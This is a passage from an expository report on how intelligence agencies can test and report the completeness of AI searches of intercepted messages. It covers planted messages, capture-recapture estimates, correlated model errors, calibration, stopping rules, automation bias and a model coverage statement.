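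For an intelligence agency, the equivalent is to plant messages in a separate copy of the corpus that cannot be used for any real report. Staff outside the analytic team would keep a list of the planted messages' identifiers, because labeling the messages themselves would reveal to the system which ones to find. Before a real report is issued, software would check its citations and the marked messages against that list. The agency would also have to delete the indexes, summaries and notes that the system made from the copy, since these can contain a planted claim without its identifier.

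The drawback of planting messages in a separate copy is that the agency tests one run and relies on another, in which the agent may search differently. Planting messages in the live corpus would test the run that produces the report, and software could remove them before drafting. But by then the agent may have used a name or code word from a planted message in later queries, and removing the message would not undo those searches. If the agency tests a live run at all, it should repeat the analysis without the planted messages and issue only the second report.

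## Second searches, challengers and the system's own estimate of what is missing

A test with planted messages covers only the kinds of message that the agency thought to write. A second search of the same corpus can supply real test items. If another system finds 450 relevant messages on its own, the agency can count how many the first system also found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

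### Estimating the total from two searches

Suppose the first system in the smuggling case finds 500 messages that reviewers confirm as relevant (earlier examples assumed 400). A second system searches without seeing the first one's results and finds 450, of which 400 are also on the first list. The first system therefore found 400 of the second system's 450 messages, or 89%. If it found the same share of all N relevant messages, its 500 messages are 89% of the total, so

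N = 500 × 450/400 ≈ 562.

This is Mills's formula for inserted software errors, with the second system's finds in place of the inserted errors. The two systems found 550 different messages (500 + 450 − 400), so about 12 were missed. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed is roughly 7 to 24, which looks very precise.

Now add 200 relevant messages in a code that neither system can read.

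| | No hidden messages | 200 hidden messages |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first system | 500 | 500 |
| Found by the second system | 450 | 450 |
| Found by both | 400 | 400 |
| Estimated total | 562 | 562 |
| True total | 562 | 762 |
| Share of relevant messages found by either system | 98% | 72% |

The formula uses only messages that at least one system found, so even with 20,000 hidden messages, the estimate would stay at 562 and the confidence interval would not widen. Both calculations assume that the searches are independent, meaning that the second search is as likely to find a relevant message the first system missed as one it found.

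Messages that are merely hard to find cause the same error. Suppose 400 relevant messages are plain and 400 are coded, and each system finds 98% of the plain ones and 10% of the coded ones at random. Each system finds 432 messages, 388 of which the other also finds, and the formula estimates a total of 481. Together they have found 476, so the agency would conclude that it had 99% of the relevant messages when it had 60%.

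The estimate can also be far too high. If the agency shows the second system the first list and tells it to look elsewhere, the overlap might fall from 400 to 100, and the formula would give a total of 2,250. The second system must therefore work without seeing the first list.

Running the same model twice is a poor way to get a second search. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had people and language models screen 1,131 titles and abstracts for a review of research on gaze. Reading the full texts later confirmed 316 eligible studies. Two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same instructions each kept 82 to 83% of these studies, and 29 were kept by only one run.

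These figures imply that the two runs shared about 246 eligible studies and found about 275 between them. Capture-recapture would estimate that the runs together missed about one study. They actually missed about 40, and the true number may be higher because the researchers did not read the full text of every study.

### Chao's estimator as a stopping rule

With more than two searches, an agency can use the number of searches that found each item. The statistician Anne Chao published an estimator in 1987 that needs only two counts: f₁, the number of relevant items that exactly one search found, and f₂, the number that exactly two searches found. The estimated number that every search missed is

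f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂).

There are probably many more items still to find if most of those found so far turned up only once, but few if most turned up at least twice.

In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) used this formula to decide when a document review can stop. In their method, four machine-learning classifiers and a random selector take turns proposing documents to a human reviewer. The software records which of the five proposed each relevant document.

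In one example, the collection held 2,481 documents, of which 120 were relevant. After 500 decisions, the reviewer had found 92 of them. Exactly one of the five methods had proposed 40 of these, and exactly two had proposed 33, so

f₀ = 40²/(2 × 33) ≈ 24.

This gives a total of about 116, with a 95% confidence interval of 103 to 145. The cautious version of the rule divides the number found by the upper end of that interval, and the review stops only when the result reaches the target. Here the result is 92/145, or 63%, although the true recall was 77%.

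Chao's estimator allows some documents to be harder to find than others, but when they are, it gives only a lower bound on the total. It assumes that the methods search independently and that the number of methods that find a given document follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare, independent events. This estimate would also leave out the 200 hidden messages, because they add nothing to f₁ or f₂.

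Bron and colleagues trained the classifiers separately, but all four ranked documents by the frequencies of the same set of up to 3,000 words. A document with uninformative wording could therefore rank low with all of them, and only the random selector would be likely to pick it. Bron and colleagues suggest trying estimators that allow for dependence between the methods in future work.

They tested the rule in 2,820 simulated reviews of 94 collections. With a target of 95% recall, the cautious version averaged 95.9% but reached the target in only 70% of runs. When they used the best estimate instead of the top of the interval, average recall fell to 84%, and only 10% of runs reached the target. A rule of thumb that doesn't estimate the total reached the target in 76% of runs, after the reviewer had read an average of 35% of the documents, compared with 40% for the cautious version.

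The collections were also much easier than the smuggling corpus, where 800 of the 10 million messages are relevant. Even in the sparsest collections, relevant documents were about 20 times as common. People could not read 40% of the smuggling corpus, so a language model would have to judge the proposed messages, and any message it misjudged would be missing from all five methods' counts.

### How often models make the same mistakes

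Researchers have mostly measured shared errors on questions with known answers. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested whether models in teamwork games could infer a teammate's intentions or habits from its behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged 11% of the teammates it had evidence about. If three copies made independent errors, all three would misjudge the same teammate 0.15% of the time. In the tests, all three did so 9% of the time, so adding two copies did little to reduce the failures.

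The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was wrong about 32% of teammates, and three copies were wrong together 16% of the time. Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors, but its copies shared most of them. An agency that upgrades its model may therefore gain less from running it several times.

Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

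This pattern also appears in forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

When n estimates have equally large errors with an average correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of

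n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models on numerical estimates. At that level, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Similar training text could explain the correlation, but so could features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key.

Satellite imagery may have the same problem. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that read images and text were together worth fewer than three independent voters. The average correlation was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families.

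Comparing systems two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, about twice the 2.3% predicted from how often each pair failed together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8%. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail. The paper has a single author, who works at a company.

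An experiment with job applications comes closer to searching a corpus. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. This shows how many items 20 systems can pass over when they rank them in similar ways, though it is not an error rate, because some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates.

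### Making the second search different

An agency gains more from a second search that fails for different reasons than from one that is slightly more accurate. Using a model from another provider helps, but perhaps not much. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers.

A keyword search differs from a language model more than a second language model would. It cannot recognise that "fruit" means gyroscopes, but it never refuses to process a message, and it finds every message containing a given name if the name is transcribed correctly. A search of phone numbers and calling patterns ignores the text, so it could pick out "the fruit comes Thursday" because of who sent it. A linguist who knows the smugglers' dialect might understand a message that both models classified as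 small talk.

People can share blind spots too, as the analysts focused on attacks inside Yemen did in 2009. The searches can also share a fault in the data. If they all use the same transcripts, a call that was garbled in transcription will be missing from every list, so at least one search should start from the original recordings.

The agency should keep every message that any of the searches finds and have people check the additional ones. A majority vote would discard a relevant message that only one system found. On the Colombian legal questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Figalová and colleagues cite larger studies in which keeping everything that either of two reviewers selected could improve recall. This applied both to pairs of a person and a model and to pairs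 of models. The gain varied between reviews, and people had more to read.

Planted messages can show whether two search systems are different enough for capture-recapture. Suppose each system misses 18 of 60 planted coded messages. If their errors were independent, about five messages would be missed by both. If 15 are missed by both, the systems miss mostly the same messages, and the agency should not use capture-recapture for messages of that kind.

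### Rewarding whoever finds an omission

Software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws in their products. An agency could similarly reward analysts or contractors with the necessary clearance for finding relevant messages that the system missed. It could also run other AI systems as challengers and score them on their valid finds. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. A claim that an analysis is complete is a claim about every message in the corpus.
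2. A single relevant message that the system missed refutes the claim.
3. Checking that message is cheap, even if finding it was hard.
4. The agency should therefore reward whoever finds such a message.

The first two steps hold for a strict claim, such as that nobody in the network mentioned a second port, but not for a claim of 80% recall. If the system found 400 relevant messages, challengers would have to produce more than 100 that it missed to refute the recall claim.

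A reviewer can easily confirm that a message is relevant when it names the port, but expert reviewers often disagree about less obvious messages. A reward makes this worse because it gives challengers a reason to submit borderline messages and the agency a reason to reject them. The agency should set the rules for relevance beforehand and appoint a reviewer who does not know who submitted each message. If messages are relevant only in combination, the challenger should submit all of them and explain the connection.

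The agency could also add the missed message to the material, run the analysis again, and pay the challenger more if the report changes. Challengers would then have less reason to submit another message about a shipment the report already describes.

If nobody finds an omission, the agency may have learned very little. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the system missed a decisive message, and that a challenger would find such a message with probability d. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the system missed one is

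(1 − d)/(2 − d).

The chance falls from 50% to 9% if d is 90%, but only to 44% if d is 20%. The agency can estimate d by testing the challenger with planted messages.

Adding challengers helps only if they have different blind spots. For example, there might be a 50% chance that an analysis omitted a relevant message, which each challenger would find half the time. If three independent challengers find nothing, the chance of an omission falls to 11%. If all three would miss the same messages, it falls only to 33%, the same as with one challenger.

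A reward is therefore better for showing that the system missed something than for confirming that it found everything. A successful challenge is useful even if the agency never claimed to have found everything, because it reveals a fault and may help the agency find similar messages. Challengers work best if they know what the system has found, but capture-recapture requires a second search made without that knowledge. An agency that wants to use both methods should finish the second search before it shows challengers what the system found.

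### Debate and critique between models

Researchers also have AI models debate or criticise one another's answers. A critic cannot find messages that the system never marked unless it can run its own searches of the corpus.

Chen points out that if a debate ends with a choice among the answers the models have already given, it cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Debate could do better if the argument led one of the models to run a new search.

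Critics can also make the same errors they are supposed to find. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A critic that also reads "the fruit comes Thursday" as small talk will agree with the decision to set the message aside.

Figalová and colleagues cite a 2026 study of document screening by Akinseloyin and colleagues. Averaging the relevance scores of several cheap models worked well, but debate and a final decision by another model did not consistently improve the results. On this evidence, an agency should pay for a different kind of search before it pays for a debate.

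### Asking the system how much it missed

The simplest check is to ask the system what share of the relevant material it has found. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can estimate this share, using documents whose full contents the researchers knew. In the first part of the test, an AI agent was given a document's topic and abstract and had up to 100 search queries to find the remaining passages. Each query returned every passage of the document that was similar enough to it.

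The documents were 120 Wikipedia articles, averaging 46 passages each, and 80 surveys of machine-learning research, averaging 103. The best results were 42.5% of the passages for the Wikipedia articles, from GPT-oss-20b, and 29.2% for the surveys, from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The search never returned irrelevant passages, which made the task easier in that respect than searching the smuggling corpus.

How earlier results were presented to an agent mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-oss-20b found 30.2% of the Wikipedia passages when given its full history of queries and results, and 42.5% when shown each retrieved passage only once. With the full history, the agents soon began to repeat similar queries. GPT-oss-20b found 50.8% when given an outline of the article with the missing passages marked, but no agency has such an outline for its intercepts.

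The six models found 40 to 68% of the passages in articles about automobiles but only 10 to 19% in biomedical articles, so an agency cannot assume that recall measured on one subject will hold for another.

The content filter of Qwen3-235B's provider, Alibaba Cloud, blocked the model at every step on the articles about Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng, so the model found none of their passages. The filter also blocked some steps on two other Chinese politicians. It stopped only 3.1% of the model's steps overall, but almost 98% of the blocked steps concerned Chinese history. An agency that looked only at the overall rate could overlook a complete failure on one subject.

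In the second part of the test, the models received randomly chosen passages from a document and estimated what share of the whole they had. Four of the six models were less accurate than if they had always guessed the average share. All six tended to guess too high when they had almost none of the document. Gemini 2.0 Flash often described the passages as nearly complete when most of the document was missing.

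None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. The researchers chose smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to limit the cost. Current leading models may search better and estimate more accurately how much they have missed, but an agency would have to test this on its own material. The models' training data may also have included the Wikipedia articles, which would make missing items easier to guess than they would be in secret messages.

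### Calibrating the estimate

An agency can correct for a model's poor estimates with conformal calibration, a method that uses past errors to put an interval around each new estimate. It works as follows:

1. Collect n cases in which the true share found, c, is known.
2. Have the model estimate the share in each case, and call its estimate ĉ.
3. Calculate the size of each error, |c − ĉ|, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
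4. For 90% coverage, take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
5. For a new case, report the interval from ĉ − q to ĉ + q.

Kim and colleagues used 297 calibration cases for Wikipedia, so q was the 269th smallest error. If a new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 298 positions in the combined ranking. So the chance that it is no larger than q is at least 269/298, or just over 90%. This holds however poor the model's estimates are, because worse estimates produce a wider interval.

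The intervals reached the intended 90% coverage for every model, but they were very wide. The table gives q for each model and the resulting Wikipedia interval for a system that estimates it has found 80% of the material. The intervals are capped at 100%.

| Model | q, Wikipedia | q, surveys | Interval for an estimate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.38 | 0.37 | 42 to 100% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.46 | 0.48 | 34 to 100% |
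| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 29 to 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 24 to 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 23 to 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 | 0.72 | 6 to 100% |

The researchers propose that a search stop when the lower bound of the interval reaches a chosen target. But even if GPT-oss-120b estimated that it had found everything, its lower bound would be only about 62% for Wikipedia. With these intervals, the lower bound could not reach 80% for any of the six models.

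The 90% is also an average over all cases. If a tenth of an agency's cases involved coded messages, the intervals could be wrong in all of those and still reach 90% overall.

Conformal calibration needs cases with known answers to calculate the errors. An agency could use closed cases that people have searched exhaustively, or corpora with planted messages, but either would have to resemble the new case. Kim and colleagues calibrated on random selections of passages, whereas a real search tends to find the easy passages first. They acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold in real searches, and they did not test the stopping rule in one.

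A 90% interval also requires at least nine known cases, and with exactly nine, q is the largest error. The SKYNET test had only seven known couriers, so the method could not have ruled anything out at 90% coverage.

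## Deciding when coverage is sufficient and reporting it

An agency could always read another 3,000 messages, run a third search or pay another challenger, but none of these would prove that the system missed nothing, so at some point the agency has to stop checking and issue the report.

### When another check is worth its cost

The agency should keep checking while the loss it can expect to avoid is greater than the cost of the next check. In symbols, a check is worth making if

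p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the system missed something that would change the decision, d is the probability that the check would find it, L is the loss from deciding without it, and c is the cost of the check, including any harm from delay. If the check finds nothing, p falls to

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd),

and the agency applies the rule again to the next check.

Suppose the analyst in the smuggling case writes a monthly report on whether traffic through the port is rising (the figures in these two examples are invented). One missing message would hardly matter, but a translation model that failed on a whole dialect could reverse the reported trend. The agency estimates a 10% chance of such a failure. A wrong trend would waste about $50,000 on misdirected customs inspections before anyone noticed. Two reviewers could read 300 messages in the dialect in four days, at a cost of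 $3,000, and would detect a failure 80% of the time. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.80 × $50,000 = $4,000, so the check is worth making. If they find no failure, the chance of one falls to about 2%. Even a perfect second check would then save only about $1,100 on average, so the agency should stop.

Now suppose the report states that a ship is carrying missile parts, and a commander plans to board it by force. The agency thinks there is a 5% chance it overlooked a message showing that the cargo is something else. A mistaken boarding could kill people and start a wider conflict, a loss the agency values at $500 million. The table shows each possible check on its own.

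| Further check | Chance of finding the message | Cost | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same system again | 2% | $200 | $500,000 |
| Search by phone numbers and calling patterns | 20% | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Have linguists listen to the suspects' original calls | 30% | $50,000 | $7.5 million |
| Read a random 3,000 set-aside messages | 0.03% | $30,000 | $7,500 |

The first three are worth making. The random sample is not, because it would almost never contain the one decisive message.

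If the first three checks fail independently and all find nothing, the chance of an overlooked message is still 2.8%, and the expected loss from a mistaken boarding is about $14 million. The commander can use the rule to decide when to stop searching, but deciding whether to board requires comparing the remaining risk with the harm of letting the ship go.

The harm from delay can also be a reason to end a search early. If the linguists need a day, and there is a one in five chance that the ship will unload missile parts in that time and cause $100 million of harm, waiting costs about $20 million on average, which is more than the $7.5 million the linguists would save on average. The agency should then skip the check and tell the commander that it was skipped.

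The rule's obvious weakness is that its inputs are partly guesses. Planted messages can help the agency estimate d, but nobody can observe p, and an agency that is too confident in its search will set p too low and stop too soon. Someone outside the analytic team should therefore set p. The loss is even harder to estimate, but the agency can often avoid doing so by calculating the break-even loss, c/(pd). For the linguists, this is about $3.3 million. A commander can usually say whether a mistaken boarding would be worse than that.

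### RAND's argument about measures

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, argue that an agency should choose its measures of performance according to what happens next to the system's output. They do not try to quantify the harm caused by omissions. They distinguish four roles that a system can have.

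| Role | Example | What an evaluator can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Information prioritisation | Recommending reports to an analyst | The effect of errors on the analyst's work |
| Collection support | Using intercepts to direct a satellite | The effect of errors on later collection |
| Automated analysis | Transcribing, translating and summarising intercepts | Only a baseline standard |
| Evaluation support | Sorting finished reports by national priority | Only a baseline standard |

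In information prioritisation, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, which an agency can measure in hours, but Ish and colleagues consider it difficult to defend any particular figure for the harm done by a missed item. Their mathematical model therefore predicts what share of the useful items an analyst will find for a given amount of reading. In the model, the system marks each item as useful or not, and the analyst reads a fixed percentage of everything that arrives.

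The smuggling case can illustrate the results. Suppose 800 messages are relevant and the agency has to choose between two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages marked | 500 | 5,000 |
| Relevant messages among them | 400 | 600 |
| Messages sorted wrongly | 500 | 4,600 |
| Relevant messages found by an analyst who reads 500 | 400 | 60 |
| Relevant messages found by an analyst who reads 5,000 | 400 | 600 |

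System B makes nine times as many errors but is better for an analyst who has time to read 5,000 messages. Ish and colleagues show with artificial examples that a less accurate system can be more useful, and that the choice between two systems can depend on how much of the output people will read. Under most conditions, the best threshold makes the system mark exactly as many items as the analyst can review.

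That threshold fits the analyst's workload but may not fit the stakes of the decision. An agency with time to read 500 messages would set the system to mark 500, even if the decision justified assigning more readers. The model can also help the agency decide whether to assign them, since it predicts how many more useful items extra reading would yield. But the agency has to supply the system's error rates, which it can only get from tests.

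Ish and colleagues recommend choosing the measures before building a system, measuring again regularly after deployment, and teaching the officials who buy AI systems what the standard measures mean. They also argue that matching human performance is a less useful standard than it seems, because it sets a minimum but doesn't show how much a system helps.

The smuggling system performs two of the four roles. It prioritises messages and then drafts a report from them, and the drafting is closer to automated analysis. An agency can use the RAND model for the first step, but the study gives little guidance on the value of the second.

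### What decision-makers should hear about the AI

The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of how to tell decision-makers about intelligence derived from AI. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published it as *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The study drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election threat using invented results from a plausible AI classifier.

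The officials scrutinised the AI results much more than they would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. They would use its results to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and one participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

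Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for AI-related uncertainty and a rule for when to mention AI. They say a report's main text should stay readable for everyone, with technical detail available on request. They also propose training for analysts and decision-makers, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings, and formal accreditation of AI systems used in intelligence analysis.

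Their scheme for simplifying technical detail could hide omissions. An analyst would start with figures such as precision and recall, reduce them to ratings of the model's accuracy and past consistency, and combine those into one rating of statistical confidence. That rating would inform the usual statements of probability and confidence. But if a system has high precision and low recall, its output is much stronger evidence that the network uses a particular port than that it uses no other, so a single rating cannot fit both claims. Corroboration, which the officials wanted, has a similar limit because it can support what the system reported but does not reveal what the system missed.

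The interviewees generally thought that most finished products need to state only that AI was used. One reason for brevity is that details about a tool may lead readers to give its results too much weight. A brief statement is sensible when AI only helped to translate a document, but it is not enough when AI was used to select which messages anyone would read.

It is unclear how much of this the UK has adopted. The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the study in its foreword but did not commit to its recommendations. At the time, the government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems.

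*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether US intelligence analysts could meet Directive 203 while using generative AI. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, focused on two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, which require analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements and to consider alternatives. To meet them, a tool would have to cite its sources, mark direct quotations, separate facts from characterisations, and give reasons for choosing one explanation over another.

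He proposed adding a paragraph to the directive requiring analysts who use generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also recommended training for the whole workforce, a standing group to study how AI affects the standards, and an exercise to anticipate failures. In the exercise, one committee would invent situations in which analysts used an AI tool, and another would work out how the tool might contribute to an intelligence failure.

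McMahon deliberately limited his paragraph to the analyst's judgements and left out the large volume of data that AI may have processed beforehand. An analyst could therefore comply with it while knowing nothing about the search's recall. McMahon did not examine the separate requirement to use all available sources.

Directive 505 has since made some of what McMahon wanted part of US policy by keeping agency staff responsible for analysis that uses AI, but the amendments to Directive 203 do not include his paragraph. A duty to report what a search may have missed would go further than either his proposal or the current directives.

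### What a person can sign for

All these proposals leave people responsible for the finished product. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, also recommends that AI help with collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. This arrangement protects the reader only if the responsible person is likely to notice a mistake.

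People sometimes accept a machine's advice when they should not, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries to measure how readily people follow such advice. Under time pressure, participants looked at pictures of partly obscured aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

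In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge helps them see its limits.

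A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice could be right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, so they may have had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the public 23%. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer if they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the public.

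Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to over-reliance, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, although they say they cannot prove this. The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they may have needed less help. The two surveys were also three years apart.

If skill at the task protects people, the results are not reassuring for anyone who approves an AI search. The participants could see each aircraft, but the person who signs the smuggling report has not seen the 9,999,500 unmarked messages. Kahn and colleagues note that automation bias includes failing to act because a machine gave no alert, though their experiment tested only the other form, in which people follow wrong advice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which they cite, reported that people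 made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A search system that is usually right could therefore make its reviewers less watchful.

Telling people to distrust automated systems does not solve the problem either. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

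A person who has not seen the corpus can still sign for several things:

- The cited messages support the report's statements.
- Someone compared the marked but uncited messages with the report.
- The agency carried out the stated checks and reported every result, including failures.
- Given what depends on the report, further checks were not worth their cost or the delay.

The signer cannot honestly certify that the system missed nothing. An auditor is in a similar position, having tested only a sample of a company's transactions. The signature is useful if it makes one person answerable for stopping the search and that person has the time and authority to demand more checks. It is of little use if the signer has only 20 seconds, the time one officer described for each of Lavender's targets.

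### Compared with analysts working unaided

An agency that refused to use AI would still omit material. Interviewees told Hughes and colleagues that time pressure already restricts analysts to the sources that seem most relevant. Hughes and colleagues note that UK standards require comprehensive coverage, and argue that if AI can be shown to yield insights that other methods do not, an agency that declines to use it breaches this principle.

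At the pace of the San Diego team described by the Webster Commission, two reviewers would read about 4,600 of the 10 million intercepts in three months. If 800 messages were relevant and the reviewers chose at random, they would have less than a one in three chance of reading even one relevant message. In practice, they would search by keyword. At the 20% recall that legal staff achieved with keywords in the 1985 experiment, they would find 160 relevant messages, compared with the system's 400. The legal staff also greatly overestimated their recall, so unaided reviewers cannot be relied on to estimate their own recall accurately either.

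This comparison is rough because linguists who know the network might do much better than legal staff did in 1985, especially with coded messages. Different analysts also miss different things, whereas an agency that uses one system for every report may repeat the same omission in all of them. Hughes and colleagues warn that AI tuned too closely to familiar patterns could search "the same haystack repeatedly" and neglect the rest of the data.

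The stronger argument for AI is that an agency can test it more thoroughly. It can run the system on 60 planted messages overnight, change the instructions and run it again. A similar test of human reviewers would take them away from their work for weeks, and they would remember the messages the second time. But this advantage exists only if the agency runs the tests. Palmieri and colleagues found that more than twenty of the 74 studies they reviewed named invented facts as a concern, but only one measured the overall rate of invented facts in a system for open-source intelligence. That study reported 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

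### A model coverage statement

A coverage statement gives readers the results of these checks alongside the findings they qualify. For the smuggling report, the version in the main text could be two sentences long:

*The agency found no mention of a second port. Its search would probably have found a mention in plain language, but would probably have missed one in code.*

Readers who want the evidence could turn to an annex like this one. The figures are again invented.

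| | Statement |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the network moving missile parts through the named port, and does it use a second one? |
| Corpus | 10 million messages that the agency intercepted between January and June. |
| Exclusions | The software could not read 60,000 files, and nobody has examined them. It also removed 840,000 duplicates. The agency did not search other agencies' databases. |
| Search | The system ranked the remaining 9.1 million messages and passed 5,000 to a language model, which marked 500. Analysts read all 500 and judged 400 relevant. The model gave no verdict on 200 messages, so an analyst read those and found none relevant. |
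| Random sample | Reviewers read 3,000 of the readable messages that the system had set aside and found none relevant. If they judged correctly, the system missed at most about 9,100 relevant messages, with 95% confidence. |
| Planted messages | In a test copy, the system found 59 of 60 messages in plain language (98%, with a 95% confidence interval of 91 to over 99%) and 6 of 60 in code (10%, with an interval of 4 to 21%). Twenty of the 120 mentioned a second port. The system found all 10 of the plain ones and 1 of the 10 coded ones. |
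| Second search | A separate team searched by keywords and calling patterns without seeing the first results. It found 360 relevant messages, of which the system had already found 320. The other 40 did not change the findings. The overlap suggests that both searches missed about 10 more, but this estimate leaves out any kind of message that neither search can find. |
| Remaining doubt | A coded message or an unreadable file may mention a second port. Messages that are relevant only in combination may also have escaped every check. |
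| Suitable use | The report can support monitoring and further collection. Before any use of force, linguists should listen to the suspects' original calls and technicians should try to recover the unreadable files. |
| Responsibility | The analyst answers for the judgements in the report, and a separate test team answers for the figures in this statement. |

The annex gives no single figure for recall, because nobody knows how many of the real messages are in code. At the measured rates, recall would be about 89% if a tenth of the relevant messages were coded and 54% if half were. The agency should not pick one of these figures just because readers would prefer a single number.

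The system found 98% of the plain planted messages but only 89% of the relevant messages from the second search, so the plain planted messages may have been easier to find than real ones. The random sample is compatible with a recall as low as about 4% (400 out of 9,500). The agency should include this result even though it looks alarming beside the others, because only the random sample gave every readable set-aside message a known chance of inspection.

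Such an annex need not conflict with Directive 206's limits on extra references, because it describes the method and its uncertainties rather than listing sources that analysts read but did not use.

The agency should also date the statement and withdraw it when its basis changes. If an informant reveals in July that "fruit" means gyroscopes, the agency has to search the set-aside messages again, and the sentence about the second port may no longer be true.
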